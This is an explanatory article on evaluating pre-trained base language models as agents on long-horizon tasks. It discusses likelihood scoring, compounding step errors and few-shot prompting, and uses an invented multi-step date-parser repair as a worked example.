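# Evaluating pre-trained language models as agents on long-horizon tasks

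## What a pre-trained model is, and what an agent task asks of it

A pre-trained language model, or base model, is a neural network that has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. Developers later teach it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and use software tools. Many of the resulting products are agents, which work on a task by taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action, often dozens of times in a row. Evaluating a pre-trained model as an agent means finding out, before that later training, how well it handles such tasks or could learn to handle them.

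Developers want to know early whether a pre-trained model will make a good agent, because if they find out only from the finished agent, they have already paid for a training run over trillions of words. But the usual tests for pre-trained models are short questions that contain everything needed to answer them, and an agent's work is quite different.

### Predicting the next token

Text enters the model as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of L tokens, training lowers the average

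loss = −(1/L) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to token xₜ on the basis of the tokens before it. With logarithms to base 2 the loss comes out in bits. A token to which the model gave a one-in-four chance costs 2 bits, and one at even odds costs 1. A good predictor therefore needs few bits to encode a text, which is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the whole process as training a compressor on a very large body of data.

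To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. This procedure doesn't distinguish between answering a question and continuing the text, so a base model given a question may answer it or may write more questions, since many documents are lists of questions.

During a long training run, developers save copies of the model's weights. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that can be tested. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine checkpoints from a single run.

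### Three stages, and what now goes into the middle one

Pre-training in the narrow sense is the long first stage, in which the model learns from web pages, books, code and papers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes two models, the smaller of which was pre-trained on 32 trillion tokens. Post-training comes last and produces the assistant or agent. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations and tool sessions. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that earned high scores.

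Mid-training comes between pre-training and post-training and is the least clearly defined of the three. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024, though only on hearsay. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that there is no standard definition and loosely defines it as any phase between the other two. This phase typically uses more specialised data mixed with general text, and is shorter than pre-training and longer than fine-tuning. Developers also tend to use the late stages to increase how much text a model can take in at once. For the model in *IQuest-Q1* (2026), this limit rose from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens during mid-training.

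Mid-training data now often includes records of agents at work, and this matters most for evaluation. The record of one attempt at a task is called a trajectory, which *TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as an ordered series of messages, actions and observations. Ordinary pre-training data contains almost no trajectories. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the data used at NVIDIA, where the team works. The team made trajectories 10% of its mid-training mixture. Its collection holds over a million trajectories from more than ten agent programs, with about 30 million tool calls in total.

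Like NVIDIA, other developers have included agent data in training. *MidTool* (2026) describes a mixture with 9% agent trajectories. The IQuest developers ran an agent on more than a million executable tasks and kept the valid, complete records. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports an agent-focused stage of 340 billion tokens for a small model. DeepSeek also added agent data during mid-training but did not say how much.

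Developers also decide which parts of a trajectory count towards the loss. Singhal and colleagues excluded tool outputs, so their model sees them as context but isn't trained to predict them. Peng and colleagues rebuilt trajectories into question-and-answer material and trained on every token. Two base models described as trained on "agent data" can therefore have learned rather different things from it.

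"Pre-trained" now describes a stage in a model's development more than a kind of training data. The internal model that Qin and colleagues tested was trained on question-and-answer and instruction-following text in its second stage and on trajectories in its third, both before post-training. Outsiders may not have access to an earlier checkpoint. Yandex, the Russian technology company behind *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), released as its base model the checkpoint that follows a dedicated stage of training on reasoning and agent data, but not the one before that stage. When one such model beats another on an agent test, it may have had better general training, or it may simply have been trained on more transcripts that resemble the test.

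### How a text predictor comes to act

A base model only produces text. Something else has to run the commands, and that is the scaffold (also "harness"): the program that shows the model its task, executes the actions it writes and returns the results. In the set-up of Qin and colleagues, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The scaffold presents the record so far as a plain document, ending in a heading for the next thought.
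2. The model continues the document with some reasoning and then a shell command between a pair of tags.
3. At the closing tag the scaffold stops the generation and runs the command.
4. It pastes the output into the document as an observation and returns to the first step, until the model submits its work or reaches the limit of 30 steps.

Generation must stop at the closing tag. In a transcript, the text most likely to follow a command is its output, so a text predictor that kept generating would make up that output.

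*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, puts the loop in a formula. With x for the task prompt, a for actions and y for the environment's responses, the model draws its i-th action from

π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

This is still next-token prediction, but the model now conditions on all the actions and results so far. Its own actions determine much of that context. If it takes a different action a₃, it gets back a different result y₃, and it predicts everything after that from a different context.

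Most scaffolds are designed for post-trained models. They send a system prompt, wrap each message in chat-format markers and require tool calls in a fixed syntax. Qin and colleagues report that trajectories are often malformed or unstable when evaluators put a base model directly into such a scaffold. These failures may be weak evidence about whether the model could have found the bug.

### Many steps is not the same as much text

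A task is long-horizon when it takes many dependent actions, so that early choices shape later situations. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, criticizes the literature for conflating three properties. The horizon is a property of the task, defined as the number of sequential decisions between the starting state and completion. Context length is the number of tokens the model can attend to at once. Long-term memory is the ability of the system as a whole to keep information from one step or session available at a later one.

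Any of these can vary without the others. A single question about a 900-page contract needs a long context and has a horizon of about one. In the other direction, Cursor trains its model to write summaries of its own work when the context fills up and to carry on from the summary, so one task can run well past what the model can read at once. (The survey also keeps apart the "time horizon" common in news about AI progress. That figure measures a system, by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a fixed reliability such as 50%.)

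In practice, an agent can still run out of context on a long-horizon task. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding software repairs, 4.1% of attempts by one NVIDIA model failed because they filled its 256,000-token context window. The tasks were the same for every attempt, but the amount of text that accumulated depended on how the agent approached them.

### A repair task in thirteen steps

An invented example shows what dependence between steps amounts to. A small Python project has a function that parses dates, and the agent gets this instruction: "The date parser crashes on timestamps such as 2026-03-04T10:15. Make it accept them." One plausible attempt:

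| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files | A parser, an invoice module, a configuration file, tests |
| 2 | Read the parser | It accepts only year-month-day and returns a plain date |
| 3 | Call the parser on a timestamp | The reported crash |
| 4 | Read the configuration file | Python 3.6, an old version, must stay supported |
| 5 | Read the parser's tests | They check only year, month and day |
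| 6 | Edit the parser to try a second format | It now returns a date with a time attached |
| 7 | Repeat the call from step 3 | No crash |
| 8 | Run the parser's tests | All pass |
| 9 | Run every test in the project | An invoice test fails |
| 10 | Read the invoice module | It calls the parser and compares the result with a plain date |
| 11 | Edit the parser to return a plain date | File saved |
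| 12 | Run every test again | All pass |
| 13 | Submit | End of attempt |

The instruction only required the parser to accept timestamps. A correct repair must also run on Python 3.6 and return a plain date, which a second caller relies on. Both are context-dependent requirements, meaning conditions that a correct action must meet because of something found earlier in the same attempt.

They reach the agent in different ways. The line about Python 3.6 is in a file, and an agent that never opens the file gets no warning. Python 3.7 introduced a built-in function that reads both dates and timestamps, so the obvious repair is a single call to it. Suppose the agent's test machine runs a recent Python, while the final grading also runs Python 3.6. That repair then passes every test the agent can run but fails the grading. The agent can rule it out only if it still uses the line from step 4 at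 steps 6 and 11.

By contrast, the agent's own edit caused the invoice failure. If the agent had kept the plain date at step 6, the test at step 9 would have passed and the second caller would never have come up. After step 6, the copy of the parser from step 2 is also outdated, but nothing in the record marks it as such. Peng and colleagues single out this difficulty as one that a model has to learn about from trajectories, since successive edits invalidate earlier information about the same object.

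Real requests leave out at least as much. The median task description in Cursor's internal benchmark, which comes from its engineers' sessions, is 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks the company compared. The median change is 181 lines, against 7 to 10. In one task, the user complained that a retry loop reported failure even though later attempts had succeeded, and pointed to some code and logs. The cause was a bug in a build tool, which had translated one declaration wrongly. The user's message did not mention the tool, and the logs contained unrelated, misleading warnings.

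### What an evaluator may want to know

Someone who gives the date-parser task to a base model may want to measure its present behaviour, including how often the repair succeeds with these weights in this scaffold and at which step it fails. In tests by Qin and colleagues, six base models resolved between 7% and 38% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, under one scaffold and with no change to the weights. But a result from one set-up may not hold in another. Yandex left DeepSeek's smaller base model out of a comparison on hard reasoning problems because it scored close to zero in every setting the team tried without worked examples. With worked examples in the prompt, the same model scored 80.7% on a well-known mathematics test. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out an ability that a model has but does not show by default, and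 a near-zero score may reflect poor elicitation more than a lack of ability.

The evaluator may instead want to know what the model could do after post-training. That question needs to specify the post-training method, because the methods keep improving. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared openly released reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. At equal prediction quality, newer models still scored higher on a general index of capability, and their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Better post-training is the natural explanation, but some of the gain may also come from differences between the base models that their average loss doesn't capture, such as agent data in mid-training.

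The remaining question is which of two checkpoints, or two data mixtures, is better. Only their ranking matters, so a test that underestimates both models is usable if it underestimates them equally.

Training teams compare models all the time. For example, Singhal and colleagues mid-trained the same model with and without agent trajectories to decide whether to include the trajectories in the training mixture. Teams also need to measure how a model currently behaves at each step of a task to find out what a mixture lacks.

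Companies that build on a base model care about its potential under their own training recipe. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters from another company, as the foundation for Composer 2. It compared candidates on how well they predicted its internal code, their programming knowledge, how well they tracked changing state, and how efficiently they would run. These were all proxies for how good the agent would be after months of Cursor's own training.

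Safety evaluators also need to estimate a model's potential, but specifically the upper end of what it could do under recipes that other people will choose. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so a poor result from the raw model is little reassurance. Underestimating the model is the worse mistake for them, whereas a buyer would mostly regret overestimating it. Pachocki wants developers to publish base-model loss as a common yardstick for safety standards, and released OpenAI's own figures for 13 models as a start. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used those figures to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

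## Scoring answer options by likelihood, and where it fails on long action sequences

Evaluators usually test a base model by likelihood scoring, in which the model doesn't write anything. They take a question and a fixed list of answers, look up the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. This works reasonably well on multiple-choice exams, but on a task like the date-parser repair it can fail a model that would have acted well or pass one that wouldn't have.

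### Sums and averages

For a question x and an answer y made of ℓ tokens, the simplest score adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

sum(y) = Σ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁), for j = 1 to ℓ

This is the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, so the highest sum belongs to the most probable string. Every extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Evaluators therefore often divide by the length:

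average(y) = sum(y) / ℓ

Summing and averaging token log-probabilities can favour different options, and the scores alone don't establish which option is correct. Suppose option A has 4 tokens and a total log-probability of −6, while option B has 12 tokens and a total of −12. A has the higher total, but B has the higher average (−1.0 against −1.5), so length-normalised scoring selects B. If these are natural logarithms, A as a whole is about 400 times as probable as B, yet a typical token has a probability of 22% in A and 37% in B.

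*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the scoring rule affects accuracy. On HellaSwag, where the model has to pick a sensible continuation of a short passage, the largest GPT-3 model scored 57.6% with the sum and 77.2% with the average. On a set of easy school science questions, it did better with the sum, scoring 73.5% compared with 67.0% for the average. Only the scoring rule changed within each comparison, so a base model's multiple-choice score is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

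Another variant labels the options with letters in the prompt and compares only the probabilities of the letters. Option length then no longer affects the score, but the model has to use the printed list. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that base models can be bad at this. Printing the options made the models put far more probability on them, but accuracy fell substantially for two of the three base models tested.

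### Why the method suited short questions

Likelihood scoring is cheap. The model reads each option once, and the evaluator needs no sandbox, no repeated sampling and no program to extract an answer from free text. It also needs no instruction following. A base model that writes freely may never produce any of the listed answers, whereas likelihood scoring always returns one of them. (Fine-tuning removes this difficulty. Wiegreffe and colleagues mention a model fine-tuned on question answering that wrote one of the listed options 99.4% of the time.)

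The raw log-probability of the right answer also improves fairly steadily as training compute increases. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) checked this question by question in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For about 90% of the questions on the harder part of the same school science test, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. That share fell to 40% when they divided the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the listed options, and it fell further when they converted the result to right or wrong.

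If more training doubles the probability of the right answer but triples that of one wrong answer, the model has learned something but may still go from right to wrong on that question. The wrong options therefore make the multiple-choice score noisier than the probabilities it is computed from, even on exams, where each question comes with a list of options and only one is correct.

### An open action space has no list

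At step 6 of the date-parser repair, the agent can write any text it likes and the scaffold will try to run it. To apply likelihood scoring here, the evaluator has to invent a list of options, and the difficulty then depends mostly on the wrong ones. If the alternatives to a good edit are deleting the tests and listing the files again, almost any model trained on code will pass. If one alternative is the single call to a built-in function that Python 3.6 lacks, the question tests whether the model used the configuration file it read at step 4. Both questions come from the same step of the same task. (An evaluator can also drop the options and score only how well the model predicts the recorded text, which is a different measurement with its own section below.)

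A step can also have many right actions. At step 2, the agent can print the whole parser file, print its first 80 lines, open it in an editor or search it for the function's name, or it can read the configuration file first. A test made from one recorded attempt counts only one of these as correct. Whoever writes the wrong options has to check that none of them would also have worked, which can mean running each one when the options are edits to real code.

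### Equivalent wordings compete for probability

Holtzman and colleagues called a related problem "surface form competition". In their example, a model must choose what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't on the list. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", a rare phrase, so "puddle" can score highest and the model is marked wrong.

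Shell commands make this much worse, because many different strings do the same thing. In an invented example, the model at step 2 puts 60% of its probability on reading the parser, spread evenly over twelve ways of writing the command, so each gets 5%. It puts 8% on submitting the work, which can be written only one way. If the evaluator lists one of the reading commands and the submit action as the options, likelihood scoring picks submission, even though the model would read the parser in six attempts out of ten.

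Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when an evaluator can rule out this kind of error. The evaluator subtracts the total probability of the listed options from one. If the remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, giving all of it to the runner-up wouldn't change the result. With "whirlpool bath" at 0.55 and "puddle" at 0.35, the remainder is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so the choice is safe. In the shell example, the remainder is 0.87 and the gap is 0.03, so the evaluator can't rule out an error.

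Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction. It divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a short generic prompt, such as "the answer is:":

corrected score(y) = p(y | question) / p(y | generic prompt)

With this correction, rare phrases no longer score lower just because they are rare. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% with the plain sum to 58.0%. On HellaSwag it did worse than either of the standard rules. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that it tends to help when the prompt doesn't show the options and to hurt models that benefit from seeing them. An evaluator could apply the same division to shell commands, but it would only re-rank the commands on the list, not add the eleven that are missing from it.

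More generally, a language model's probabilities reflect how often people write something. In public code, the built-in function is probably a more common way to parse a timestamp than a hand-written repair for an old version of Python. A model that ignores the line from step 4 will therefore favour the built-in function, while one that uses the line can give the function a lower probability. Likelihood does respond to requirements in the context, but the evaluator gets a single number that mixes how common the code is in general with how well it fits this project.

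*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) offers some evidence on whether likelihood identifies a model's best outputs, using GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. A model with 120 billion parameters wrote 64 versions of each kernel, and Barnes kept the versions that computed the correct result. The least probable of these ran faster than the reference code in 80% of cases, compared with 50% for the most probable and 59% for a random pick. The experiment was small, with five tasks run twice each, and used one model that had already been trained on such kernels with reinforcement learning. Across all 550 correct samples, probability and speed were practically uncorrelated. The results suggest that probability is a poor guide to which working programs are good, but they don't establish that improbable code is better.

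### Recognising an action is easier than producing it

The problems so far mostly make a model look worse than it is, but likelihood scoring can also make it look better. A model chooses the right option if it gives that option more probability than the wrong ones on the list, but in a real attempt it has to generate the action from among all possible texts. Suppose the correct edit has a probability of one in a thousand and the three alternatives have one in ten thousand each. The model would answer the question correctly but write that edit only about once in a thousand attempts. If the prompt displays the options, they can also give hints. For example, an option that avoids the built-in function can remind the model that the Python version might matter.

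*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) tested base models on both choosing plans and writing commands for setting up software projects. Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized model from ByteDance, chose the right plan 89% of the time and wrote the right next command 40% of the time. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 90% and 42%. Some of the gap comes from the marking, because a written command counted only if it matched the recorded one exactly, so an equivalent command scored nothing. The tasks also differ in content, since one covers a whole plan and the other a single line. The gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much harder it is to write an action than to choose one, but it does show that an evaluator can't infer one ability from the other.

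### Situations the model did not create

A test made from a recorded attempt puts the model into situations that another agent reached. For example, a question about step 10 of the repair gives steps 1 to 9 as context. A model that would have kept the plain date at step 6 would never have reached that situation, and one that would have called the built-in function would be in a project where every test passes and the failure comes only at the final grading. Both models still get the same question about how to continue the other agent's attempt.

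A wrong answer in such a recorded-state test also doesn't affect later questions. If the model picks a bad edit for step 6, the next question still starts from the recorded edit, so the test doesn't measure whether the model can notice its own mistake, undo it or work around it. Test makers usually record successful attempts, as Qin, Xi and colleagues did, so most mistakes in the context are ones that somebody later repaired.

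Agents can do much worse when they have to build on their own earlier work. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which an agent fixes a series of bugs in the same project. It has 100 series and 304 bugs in all. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the project, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier edits. In one setting, 318 of the 663 failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same systems could fix from a correct copy. These were finished agents, and nobody has shown that base models lose the same amount. But a test that scores a model from recorded states is similar to starting each bug from a correct copy, so it may overestimate how well the model would do when it has to build on its own actions.

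### How step errors multiply

Even an accurate estimate of success at a single step would have to be converted into an estimate for the whole task. The simplest way is to assume that each step succeeds independently with the same probability p and that a single error fails the task. The probability of completing n steps is then pⁿ.

| Success per step | 13 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
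|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 21% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 88% | 74% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 693 |

The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The length of task that a model completes with probability s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% makes the manageable task five times as long, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% multiplies that length by another ten. The second improvement is barely visible on a short test of 200 questions, where it reduces the average number of mistakes from 2 to 0.2. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that progress can appear to slow on short benchmarks while the length of task that models can finish is still growing fast.

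The p in this formula is the chance that the action a model takes is good enough. Multiple-choice accuracy measures something different, for the reasons above, so raising it to the thirtieth power doesn't predict the model's success rate on a 30-step task.

### Why the steps are not independent

The formula underestimates how often agents succeed when they can recover from mistakes. In the date-parser repair, the agent made a mistake at step 6, found it at step 9 and corrected it at step 11, but the formula counts the attempt as failed at step 6. Many actions also can't do lasting damage. For example, an agent that searches for the wrong function name wastes a step and tries again.

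The formula can also be too optimistic, because one error may make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first turn, but even the best Qwen3 or Gemma 3 model in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, whereas the formula assumes that p is constant.

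Accuracy might have fallen because the record grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of those were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length had some effect. Models with over 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble with a correct history. But all of these models, including the largest, did worse as the history contained more errors. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

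They attribute the effect to training on next-token prediction, which teaches a model to continue a text in the way it is going. The most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Other models prompted to write out their reasoning still became less accurate as errors accumulated. The experiments used post-trained models. Base models have had even less training that would steer them away from plain continuation, so they seem likely to be at least as vulnerable, though this is an inference.

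Adding numbers is also very different from repairing software. A model in this task gets no outside sign that its total is wrong and would have to recalculate it from the earlier words, whereas a coding agent can see from a failing test that something needs attention. To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like it was present in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research-style questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game about household chores). They caution that deciding which steps in such records are correct is a matter of judgement.

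Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the effect in the adding task. Doing the same would be risky in the date-parser repair, where the line about Python 3.6 appears at step 4 and still matters at step 11.

A recorded-state test therefore measures p in a context close to the experiment's error-free history, the condition in which models did best.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues suggest keeping the multiplication as a baseline and measuring how far reality departs from it. The evaluator divides a task into stages that can be checked separately, starts the agent at each stage from a correct state, and multiplies the success rates to get an expected rate for the whole task. The agent then attempts the task from beginning to end, and the comparison is

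residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

In one example, an agent fixes each of four bugs 80% of the time, so the expected rate for fixing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If it succeeds in only 10% of full attempts, the residual is 1.41, meaning the actual rate is about a quarter of the expected rate. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better than expected from its success rates on individual stages, perhaps because it recovers from errors. The cause can't be determined from the residual alone.

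The ratio also becomes unreliable when success is rare, as it often is with base models. By their approximation, a model that succeeds 7% of the time needs about 100 full attempts to keep random variation in the ratio within a factor of about 1.4. This doesn't include the uncertainty in the stages.

### General benchmarks and SWE-bench Verified

If short tests miss so much, their scores should predict agent performance poorly. Qin, Xi and colleagues checked this with published results for up to twelve models. They compared the base versions' scores on MMLU (broad academic knowledge), EvalPlus (short programming exercises) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) with the post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

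Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their SWE-bench Verified scores spanned 30 points. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92, yet the three did about equally well at repairing software. All three general benchmarks had low Pearson correlations with SWE-bench Verified and high p-values, so chance could easily have produced correlations of that size. In a further comparison of five general benchmarks with four agent benchmarks, including terminal work and simulated customer service, most of the correlations were negative.

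This comparison is weaker evidence against likelihood scoring than it appears. Multiple-choice exams like MMLU suit the method, but EvalPlus and GSM8K require the model to write a program or work out a solution. All three use short, self-contained questions, so the result is evidence against that kind of question more than against likelihood scoring.

Each developer also used its own post-training recipe, and some put much more work into coding agents than others. These differences must explain part of the 30-point spread, but we can't tell how much from this comparison. Most, but not all, of the SWE-bench results came from the same scaffold. Most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, and with so few models in so narrow a range, even a real relationship would be hard to detect.

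Comparing checkpoints from a single training run avoids differences in post-training. Qin, Huang and colleagues had each checkpoint of their internal model attempt the SWE-bench Verified tasks itself. The success rate rose from 10% to 27% during the stage that introduced agent trajectories and a longer context. They also report that the agent test still separated checkpoints whose average scores on conventional benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code were nearly the same. However, an average over many benchmarks can hide individual questions that help predict agent scores. *PACE* (2026) describes predicting these scores from 100 selected non-agent items, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

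## Few-shot prompting, and where it falls short on long tasks

Evaluators usually use few-shot prompting to test what a base model writes, and not just how it scores answers it is given. They place a few worked examples before the task, and the model continues in the same way. This works well on short questions. On long tasks, the examples take up a lot of the context window, the model may copy the wrong things from them, and they rarely cover conditions that only come up halfway through.

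### How examples steer a base model

With k examples, each made of a problem x and a solution y, the prompt is

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_new

and whatever the model writes next counts as its solution. The weights stay the same. After several problems with solutions, the likeliest next text is a solution to the last problem.

Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *BOSE*, recommend a plain template for mathematics: the word "Problem:", the problem, the word "Solution:", some reasoning, and the answer in a fixed wrapper. They warn that heavy prompting can confuse a base model. Because of the examples, a model that has finished its solution also tends to write another problem, so the program cuts the text off at the next "Problem:".

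They tested whether using this template and changing how they scored multiple-choice questions made scores rise more steadily over a training run. They measured this with a rank correlation that equals 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher and 0 if the order is random. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.55 for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 0.57 to 0.65 for one with 2 billion. On one set of hard mathematics problems, it fell for both models.

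Some developers now use few or no examples. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on a new model, used examples in only two of its base-model benchmarks. One rival base model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, was so sensitive to prompting that the team chose a separate protocol for it.

### What examples convey

For some tasks, the answers in the examples don't have to be right. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced them with random ones, and performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely dropped. The examples helped mainly by showing the format, the set of possible answers and the kind of text to expect.

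Few-shot examples can also convey a style. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, turned base models into passable chat assistants with a system prompt and three examples, a method they call URIAL. Each example answer acknowledges the question, then goes through the points in detail and ends with a summary. On the team's own set of 1,000 instructions, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat some fine-tuned chat models.

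To explain this, the team had a chat model write answers and checked how its base version ranked each token. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Most of the large differences were in stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank".

The 77.7% figure does not measure how well a base model would work as an agent, because the base model was always continuing text that the chat model had written and never had to deal with the results of its own choices. A few tokens can also decide an action. In the date-parser repair, the call to the built-in function that Python 3.6 lacks differs from a safe edit in only a small part of the record.

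*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on two-turn conversations, which a GPT-4 judge graded from 1 to 10. GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 before post-training, scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second. The post-trained GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03.

Each of the three examples contained one question and one answer, which probably explains much of the drop. When the researchers extended them to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller base model, rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding more single-turn examples lowered second-turn scores, and first-turn scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning on the same single-turn material improved second-turn scores as well. A model seems to learn little beyond the kind of exchange in the prompt, so such short examples may not prepare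 it for the thirteen turns of the date-parser repair.

Correct answers in the examples also mattered much more here than in multiple-choice tasks. When Zhao and colleagues gave each question in a six-example prompt the previous question's answer, the first-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 7.81 to 2.13.

### A demonstration for the date-parser repair

Suppose that before the date-parser task, an evaluator shows the model one demonstration, in which an agent fixes a function that rounds prices wrongly. The agent lists the files, reads the function, reproduces the error, edits the code, runs the function's tests and submits. A base model can learn a lot from this, including where to write its thoughts, which tags to put around a command, and to read code before editing it.

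But the demonstration contains nothing about Python 3.6. That requirement is in the configuration file of a different project, and the agent only reaches it at step 4. The evaluator could add a demonstration in which an old Python version restricts the repair, but from that example alone the model might learn to avoid newer functions everywhere. Showing that the rule depends on the version would take at least two demonstrations, one in which the project has an old version and the agent avoids newer functions, and one in which it doesn't and the agent uses them. The other hidden requirement, returning a plain date, would need its own pair. Picking examples to match the hidden requirements also gives away part of what the task is supposed to test.

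Few-shot prompting can work on agent tasks when the examples are close to the task. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave Google's large language model PaLM-540B one or two records of a person solving a household task in the text game ALFWorld, with thoughts written between the actions. The model's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of earlier agents trained on thousands of tasks.

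The examples in that experiment always came from the same type of task as the test. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) instead gave models examples of a different task in the same household, and performance fell sharply even though the available actions were the same. Examples of placing one object, for instance, didn't reliably help the models place two. The models had already gone through post-training, so weak instruction following is unlikely to explain the drop.

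Adding two failed actions to the example records raised GPT-4's success rate from 23% to 50%, which suggests that flawless demonstrations aren't always the most useful. The same change lowered Claude Opus's rate from 57% to 53%, so an evaluator can't assume that the best examples for one model are the best for another.

### Examples fill the context

A worked mathematics problem takes a few hundred tokens as a few-shot example, but an agent's trajectory is much longer because it also contains every file the agent opened and every test report it received. Three trajectories of 40,000 tokens each would fill 120,000 tokens of a 128,000-token context window, leaving 8,000 for the whole repair.

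Early checkpoints have even less room in their context windows. Qin, Huang and colleagues' internal model had a context length of 8,000 tokens in its first two training stages, so none of these trajectories would have fit. Length is also a problem for tests made from recorded runs. Qin, Xi and colleagues put three examples before most of their questions so that a program could extract the answers, although many of the questions already exceeded 16,000 tokens.

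The scaffold also has to resend the examples at every step. Over thirteen steps, 120,000 tokens of examples add up to 1.56 million input tokens, though saving the model's internal results for text it has already read avoids most of the repeated computation. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* that each additional trajectory adds around 100,000 tokens per task on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated email, payment and shopping apps.

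This study is about agents in general, not base models, but two of its results are useful for choosing examples. Adding a single trajectory from the most similar solved task raised success by 29 percentage points over a prompt without examples. With a fixed, hand-written trajectory instead, success was 16 points lower than with the similar one.

The other result is for short snippets of solved tasks. After each thought the agent writes, a program searches the solved tasks for a similar thought and adds the steps around it to the end of the prompt, for the next step only. This improved performance and added almost nothing to the cost of running the agent. It might also help with requirements that come up late. If the agent writes down at step 4 that Python 3.6 must stay supported, the search could find a run in which another agent had to deal with an old version. But the agent has to notice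 the requirement first, and someone has to collect the solved tasks. The score also depends on the search program, not only on the model.

### Copied details, invented output and malformed actions

An example doesn't show which of its details are incidental. After the demonstration about prices, a base model might try to open the pricing file, which the date-parser project doesn't have. This wastes only one step if the model recovers from the error message. A copied test command can do more harm if it runs without an error but checks the wrong thing.

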